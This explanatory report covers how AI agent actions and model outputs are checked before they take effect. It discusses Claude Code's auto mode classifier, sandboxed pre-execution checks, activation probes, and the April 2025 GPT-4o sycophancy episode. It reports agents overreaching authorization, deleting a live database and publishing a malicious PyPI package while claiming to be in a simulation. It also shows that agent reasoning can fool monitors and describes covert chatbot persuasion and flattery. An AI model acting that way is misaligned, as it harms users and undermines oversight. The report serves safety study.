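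A rating for the whole system works best when the system does one job for a known group of people. Government benefits programs usually use systems like this, and the questionnaire is written for them, with questions about which decision the system supports and which clients it serves. But the same chatbot may write a birthday poem for one user and draft a warning that another user sends to everyone in a city. Both outputs would have the same rating, so an operator could not use it to choose which one to read.

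## Judging an AI agent's action before it runs

Some companies now use software that judges each of an AI agent's actions just before it takes effect, instead of rating the whole system once. The best-documented example is in Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code on its user's computer.

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that people had stopped reading them closely. In March 2026, it described an alternative called auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks actions. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although some automated uses still started with manual approval.

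### What auto mode checks, and in what order

Each action goes through up to four steps.

1. Auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and specific actions that the user has approved in advance. It ignores very broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder. Programmers usually keep a record of every version of these files, so they can review an edit and undo it.
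3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. Auto mode asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore typically makes the agent try once more, without taking any of the user's time.

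If an automated check is cheap enough, the operator can run it on every action without estimating the action's reach. With the invented figures used earlier, a review prevented half a cent of harm per person reached. An automated check that catches bad actions equally well and costs a tenth of a cent is therefore worthwhile even for an action that affects one person. An estimate of reach is still useful for deciding which actions need a more expensive check, such as a person's approval.

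The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because they might contain hostile instructions, but they often also contain the facts that determine how far an action's effects reach, such as who owns a file or how many records a table contains.

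Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar gate, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Its classifier is more lenient when the security stakes are lower, and it can open the files a command would use before deciding. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of conversations at least once. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions it misses.

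### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own employees. It also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what its user wanted.

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 overreaching actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

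The second stage cut the number of false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the fast filter had flagged. It could not catch the dangerous actions that the filter missed, because it never received them.

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

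The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 cases, which adds further uncertainty. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample contains no overreach that went unnoticed. If unnoticed cases are also harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher.

An outside test in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues), produced a much worse result. The test gave Claude Code 128 requests that left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to touch. For example, a user asked the agent to cancel an old job on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization, or 81%.

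Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. The files in this test recorded the state of working systems, so an edit could do as much damage as a command. CrowdStrike similarly tested its content files less than its programs. The classifier also let through 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did review (70%), and it blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%).

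The 81% and the 17% measure different things. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made their cases unusually hard. They also used four invented tasks and one model, and ran each request once. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The test does show that a gate's miss rate depends on the kind of case it checks.

### Recognizing the danger but misreading consent

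In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might try to overwrite the project's shared history, even though the user had said nothing about overwriting work that colleagues rely on. Anthropic says the classifier found signs of approval without checking whether they amounted to "consent for the blast radius of the action". The company tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

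A gate could reduce this problem by showing the user the extent of the action before asking for approval. A user can easily approve "Delete old branches?" without thinking, but "Delete 214 branches, including 180 that belong to other people?" gives them a reason to stop. Writing the second prompt requires counting the branches and looking up their owners, which is a small estimate of reach.

The April test suggests that the classifier reacted more to the number of items in a command than to who owned them. It missed 94% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single target, and 78% when the request described a broad group. Ji and colleagues caution that part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. When the request concerned a high-impact system, misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier flagged more authorized and unauthorized actions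 alike on such systems, without getting much better at telling them apart.

A check on how many people an action will affect also can't rely on the user's consent alone, because a user can accept a risk to their own files but not on behalf of the thousands of people who may depend on a database. If a user clearly asks an agent to send a false warning to 200,000 subscribers, the subscribers still haven't consented. Auto mode has some rules that protect other people, including one against changing shared resources. By August 2026, Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the classifier should never allow even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company.

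### People against the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

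The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. The classifier's rate did not change. Showing people fewer requests would probably help only a little, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

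Having a person review commands alongside the classifier would have helped almost not at all in this study. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The study provides limited evidence about real work. The testers used an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A programmer with access to a live database might read more carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous, so we can learn little from the comparison about cases where the danger is obvious but the user's consent is in doubt. Those cases caused most of the classifier's earlier misses. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used, or how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands,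 which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the default, where it also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

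These test results vary more than the headline comparison suggests. The table adds two sets of artificial cases: attempts to send private data elsewhere, and attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic used the Apollo attacks to improve the classifier.

| Dangerous actions tested | Source | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
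| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Anthropic | 7% |
| 1,053 commands shown to paid testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% |
| 142 unauthorized actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

An operator would have to test the gate on its own dangerous cases to learn the miss rate on its systems. Even Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, but the August study gives reason to doubt that people will review a request well if it looks like all the others.

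### A severity scale that does not count people

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10.

- A 0 is a completely reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a temporary file.
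- A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- A 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in what they were working on. The figures also cover only flagged sessions.

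The severity scale combines damage with reversibility and does not count people. Deleting rows from a production database is a 7 in the company's example, whether the rows belong to three customers or three million. A source code leak is a 10, although the company's customers may never notice it. "Company-wide" describes a breadth of harm, but the number of people who depend on a company can vary greatly from one company to another.

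Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls has the same gap. Anthropic had Claude judge each call's reversibility and also rate its risk from 1 to 10, where 10 means that a mistake could cause substantial harm. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and installing fixes on live web applications averaged 3.6. But a laboratory accident might badly injure two people, while a faulty fix might lock a million users out of their accounts. The ratings may well be right about the harm to each person, but an operator would need to multiply them by the number of people affected before using them in the decision rule.

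### Finding out what an action would affect

Agents seem to take little account of how far the effects of their actions could spread. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 requests based on 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Half placed the task on a contained system and half on a shared or live one. They tested five combinations of agent software and model, all of which could act without approval.

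The agents acted on 65.5% of the requests about contained systems and 64.0% of those about shared ones. When the target was unclear, they mostly guessed. The share of actions that hit something other than the intended target rose from 10% when the request named the target exactly to 75% when the target was least clear. Only the wording of the requests changed, so the test shows how agents respond to being told that a system is shared. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may be more careful.

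Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks with a single, separate object, such as one file or one issue report, and in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks that went through a shared mechanism, such as the rules that direct visitors to servers. An operator could use this distinction as a simple impact tier and require stronger checks for every change to a shared mechanism. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in such changes.

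Even a careful classifier cannot always tell from a command's text how much the command will affect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files by running instructions stored in the project. The same command text deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its entire history in another.

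Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to accept it. It works as follows.

1. Caper saves a copy of the workspace, which is isolated from the internet.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which outside connections it attempted.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
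5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool would delete or overwrite something important, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same command was safe. The table shows how often harm occurred on the dangerous tasks and how often the gate blocked the safe ones.

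| Information for the model that approves commands | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Judging commands by their predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as judging them by their observed effects, but the predictions were so uncertain that the model also blocked most of the safe commands. Running the command removed most of that uncertainty, much as loading CrowdStrike's file on a few test machines would have revealed its fault.

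In Claude Code, replacing the built-in check with Caper reduced the harm rate on the dangerous tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both checks used the same OpenAI model in this comparison, so the 62.7% is not the miss rate of the classifier that Anthropic's customers use. Caper's sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command on another set of tasks, and the model calls cost about two cents per task.

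The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. When a command tries to contact a live service, Caper can record the attempt but cannot show what the service would have done. It would reveal an attempt to email 200,000 addresses if the command reads them from a file. To estimate how many people a server restart would affect, the operator still needs a map of which services depend on the server and how many people use each one.

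A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Caper's report lists files and connections, not people, so the operator would have to supply the number of people who depend on each file.

### Reading the stakes from a model's internal activity

Running every command first, or asking a large model about each one, may be too slow or expensive for a company that handles billions of actions. A *probe* takes much less computation. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these existing activations to detect some property of the text.

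McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write examples with high and low stakes, and recorded the activations at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The most effective type of probe on their development data learns two things about each piece of text: how strongly it suggests high stakes, and how much weight it deserves. If vᵢ is the first score for piece i and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the probability of high stakes is

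p = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. (The full formula also allows for a constant.) The probe needs only about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would use.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% on low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to use alone when a false alarm directly affects users. They suggest using probes as a first filter, with a lower threshold, and sending doubtful cases to a larger model.

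Auto mode gives a second look only to actions that the filter flags. In their version of this two-stage design, the researchers instead sent the larger model the cases closest to the middle of the probe's scores and averaged the two scores. The larger model could therefore raise a score that was too low as well as lower one that was too high. For one mid-sized model, reviewing only the most uncertain 40% of cases this way worked as well as using that model on every case.

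The results depend on how the researchers chose the test conversations. GPT-4o labeled them, and the researchers removed those with ambiguous stakes, which are probably the hardest. Half of the remaining conversations had high stakes, a far larger share than in ordinary use. The probes also reacted to single words. One flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, apparently because of the word "emergency".

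An output can have high stakes without affecting many people. Several of the test sets, for example, consist of medical notes or conversations about one patient. A change to one number in a settings file looks routine even if 3 million people use the software. A probe trained to recognize alarming subject matter could easily rate the medical note higher than the settings change.

### A million actions

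When events are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Combining Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible with the probe's results shows this effect. This is only an illustration, because the probe detects high stakes in conversations, not irreversibility in actions.

Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions, 8,000 of them irreversible, and a probe detects 43% of the irreversible actions and falsely flags 1% of the rest.

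| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 3,440 | 4,560 | 8,000 |
| Reversible (treated here as harmless) | 9,920 | 982,080 | 992,000 |
| Total | 13,360 | 986,640 | 1,000,000 |

About one in four flagged actions is irreversible, even though the false alarm rate is only 1%. In a test set where half of the actions were irreversible, 98% of the flagged actions would be irreversible. The probe is equally accurate in both situations, and the percentages differ only because irreversible actions are more common in the test set.

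Replacing the probe with the best language model would raise the number caught to 4,400 and leave 9,920 false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate would help the reviewers more. A gate with auto mode's March rates of 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms would catch 6,640 irreversible actions and stop 3,968 others, so most of its flags would be correct. Auto mode's rates come from overreaching actions, though, and may not hold for irreversible ones.

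Most irreversible actions are fine, such as sending an email that the user wanted to send. At $5 a review, checking the 13,360 flagged actions would cost $66,800. Suppose one irreversible action in 1,000 is bad, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones they see. They would stop fewer than two bad actions on average, at about $39,000 each. If a bad action does $10 of harm to each person it affects, the reviews are worthwhile only if the average bad action would affect more than about 3,900 people.

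An email to one customer falls far short of that, and an email to 200,000 subscribers far exceeds it, so the operator should also look up the number of recipients. Suppose only 100 of the 3,440 irreversible actions and 100 of the false alarms have more than 1,000 recipients or dependent users. Reviewing those 200 would cost $1,000, and the reviewers could spend much longer on each.

The 0.8% estimate is also uncertain. The study sampled individual tool calls, so agents that make hundreds of small edits count for more than agents that send one important message. About half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. An operator whose agents mainly handle payments or letters to customers could have a much higher share of irreversible actions, and would then get fewer false alarms for each irreversible action it caught.

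### When a test turns out to be real

All of these checks depend on someone knowing what the action is connected to. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. The models ran without the company's usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

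In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, which would have reached nobody if the environment had been simulated. The number of people affected is unknown. Unlike with CrowdStrike, nobody could have looked up the audience beforehand, because a new package has no users yet.

The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic showed the same evidence, piece by piece and without the earlier context, to other copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing its task, and that its stated belief may not fully explain its actions. An estimate of reach based on that stated belief would have been zero people.

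Even a small chance that an agent's environment is real should be enough to change the estimate. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, and a package would reach 100,000 people if the environment is real. The expected reach is 5% of 100,000, or 5,000 people, which is above the earlier threshold of 1,000. To bring it below the threshold, the agent would need to be more than 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and have good reason to be.

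An agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a gate. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which reviews actions after they happen, on the record of this incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

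Hiding the explanations is not enough if the rest of the record also looks like an exercise. Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on three of the incidents. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the PyPI case and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third. The company suspects that the third record looked unusually like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is told not to block.

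Less dramatic versions of this mistake happen in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. An estimate based on the test environment would have put the number of affected customers at zero.

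The operator is better placed than the agent to tell whether a system is real. Before a test, someone can check from inside the environment whether it can reach the internet. In daily work, the operator can give the agent access only to the test database, so that customers are not affected if the agent is wrong about which database it is using.

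## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and effects spread over many outputs

Checking each output or action separately can miss a fault that does little harm in each but recurs in millions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

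An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That is the total number of users, and neither account estimates how many of them received a sycophantic reply.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

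The company had several kinds of evidence before release:

- Offline tests, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch felt that its behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

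The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Releasing the update in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its files, would have helped only if OpenAI had watched for the right signs. The trial had already given a small group access to the model. Flattery is harder to notice than a crash because users who enjoy it may give it a thumbs-up.

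### Whether to rate the reply or the tendency

A *tendency* is a behavior that a model shows at some rate across its outputs. The April update suggests an argument for rating tendencies:

1. Each reply reached one person.
2. A gate based on the reach of each output would therefore have passed nearly all of them.
3. The harm came from a tendency that millions of replies shared.
4. An operator should therefore estimate reach and harm for the tendency, not for the single reply.

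ChatGPT shows a reply only to the user who asked, so estimating an initial audience of one is almost always right. The reply can still affect others, for instance if the user posts it online or quits a job on its advice. But most replies would affect no more than a handful of people, far below the earlier threshold of 1,000.

A gate based only on reach would therefore have let nearly everything through. A gate based on the full decision rule might have caught more, because one reader was enough to justify a review when the harm per person exceeded $10,000. Some replies may have been that dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. An operator should stop a reply that severe even if only one person will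 read it.

OpenAI has since introduced checks of this kind. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that can send single messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a more careful model (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews the conversation when the company detects a user planning to harm others. Neither check depends on how many people will read the reply.

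A severity check can miss replies that are dangerous only in context. "Trust your instincts" is harmless advice for someone choosing a paint color, but not for someone who wants to stop taking medication. The relevant facts may also be several messages back. In 2026, OpenAI described signs of risk as sometimes subtle and spread across messages. A check that stops only severe cases will also let through all the mild flattery.

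The claim that most of the harm came from millions of mild replies is the hardest to support, because OpenAI has published no estimate of the harm. A few dangerous replies could have done most of it. As an invented example, suppose mild flattery did 10 cents of harm to each of 5 million people, and dangerous advice did $50,000 of harm to each of 100 people. The flattery would have done $500,000 of harm in total, and the dangerous advice $5 million. A severity check that caught half of the dangerous replies would then prevent five times as much harm as removing all the mild flattery.

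But if the update caused both, withholding it would have prevented the whole $5.5 million. The case for rating the tendency therefore holds as long as the replies share a cause that the developer can measure and remove, even if most of the harm isn't mild. The developer still needs severity checks for dangerous replies that have other causes, or that remain after it has made the tendency rarer.

Rating a tendency is also narrower than Canada's approach of giving a whole system one impact level, because a tendency is a single behavior with a measurable rate.

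### Five million replies against one post

If a model gave similar bad replies to 1% of its 500 million weekly users, one reply each, the replies would reach 5 million people, five times as many as a single bad post seen by a million.

| | One post | Similar replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| People who see each one | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| People reached in total | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
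| Outputs held by a gate set at 1,000 people | 1 | 0 |

The replies reach five times as many people as the post, but the gate stops only the post. Lowering the threshold to one person would be impractical. If each user receives 20 replies a week, the operator would have to review 10 billion replies a week, which would cost $50 billion at the earlier price of $5 each.

The operator could instead read a random sample of the new model's replies before release. One reply in 2,000 is bad in this example, so a sample of 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad reply and would cost $30,000 to read. Random sampling works much better here than it did for the earlier heavy-tailed batch because the harm is spread over many similar replies.

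The reviewers would still have to recognize the fault, and one flattering reply among 6,000 could pass for ordinary politeness. They would be more likely to notice it if they saw the old and new models' replies to each message side by side, because a general shift toward agreement would then show up repeatedly.

### Reach multiplied by effect size

Five million people is a large audience, but a compliment that its reader forgets within the hour does almost nothing. The total effect of a tendency is

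total effect = people reached × average effect per person.

A field experiment shows how much the second factor can vary. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

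Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on that question could be zero. The open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, and the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

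One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised that share to 60% by the end.

The arguments were also weak when participants did encounter them. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many conversations that included persuasion as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained discussion.

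Suppose a company with 500 million users got the same results. The covert campaign, applied to all of them, would shift 5 million people, and open conversations with 1% of them would shift about 1 million. The covert campaign would reach 100 times as many people but shift only about five times as many. If the company could hold open conversations with 5% of its users, those conversations would have the larger effect.

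The 1-point figure is an average over everyone whose chatbot had the covert instruction, including the 40% who never encountered the subject. An operator who multiplied it by only the 60% who did encounter the subject would adjust for lack of exposure twice.

A large audience also magnifies uncertainty. Across 500 million users, the confidence interval runs from 8 million people moved in the wrong direction to 18.5 million moved in the intended one. Effects too small to detect in a trial can still matter at ChatGPT's scale. A true effect of 0.1 percentage points would shift 500,000 people, but an experiment like this one would need about 2 million participants to distinguish it from zero, and the main comparison had 2,566.

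The experiment may overstate the lasting difference between the two methods, because participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation. In a related test by the same researchers, a chatbot's effect on opinions about social media fell by about 40% over three weeks. The results may also be of little use for estimating the effects of flattery, because the chatbot could argue about basic income only when it was relevant to the conversation, while a chatbot can flatter its user in almost any conversation.

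### What developers test before release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior or personality, even if user trials looked good. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

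A company may still release a model that does poorly on these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies in 94.5% of deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 98.6% for its predecessor, so the failure rate roughly quadrupled. A small user trial also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI described the decline as slight, released the model and continued to investigate.

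By September 2026, OpenAI was testing models in long conversations with simulated users. The tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and they score every reply in a conversation instead of only the last. They address a weakness OpenAI had identified in the April 2025 update, which didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

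Anthropic also tests for sycophancy and for the opposite fault, "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet blanket replies. A developer who measured only sycophancy could reduce it without noticing that the model had become needlessly harsh.

These tests use difficult cases, so they don't show how often a behavior will occur in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed a way for OpenAI to forecast that rate. They take recent ChatGPT conversations and replace the old model's last reply with one written by the new model. Another model then checks each new reply for specific kinds of bad behavior, and the share it flags is the forecast.

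OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Some errors were far larger. In the test on GPT-5.4, which covered 20 behaviors but not sycophancy, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1. Over all 20 behaviors, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. They were better for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

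### From rates to numbers of people

OpenAI says these forecasts have informed its release decisions, but they are rates, not numbers of people. OpenAI also doesn't list the number of users among its reasons for releasing the April update and GPT-5.1. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. One lesson it drew afterward was that no launch is small. It does cite the number of people who depend on its models as a reason to take hands-on testing more seriously, but it does not describe a rule that requires more testing as the number of users grows.

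Such a rule would need the share of users affected, which can differ greatly from the share of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages, but 0.07% of weekly users, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users is larger because one such message is enough to count a user, however many ordinary messages they also send. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.07% of roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. A sycophantic reply might put these people at particular risk, but the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed.

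OpenAI's simulation can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. With the 10 billion weekly replies assumed earlier, a behavior at that rate would still occur about 50,000 times a week. Developers therefore also need tests that try to provoke the most severe behaviors.

An update with more users justifies more testing, because a test costs the developer the same however many people use the update. Suppose the expert testers' doubts in April 2025 had implied a 10% chance that the update would do $1 of harm to 1% of users. The expected harm would be $50 with 50,000 users and $500,000 with 500 million, which would be enough to justify weeks of extra work by several testers if they were likely to find the fault. A larger audience does not necessarily call for a stricter pass mark, though, because the update's benefits grow with its audience too.
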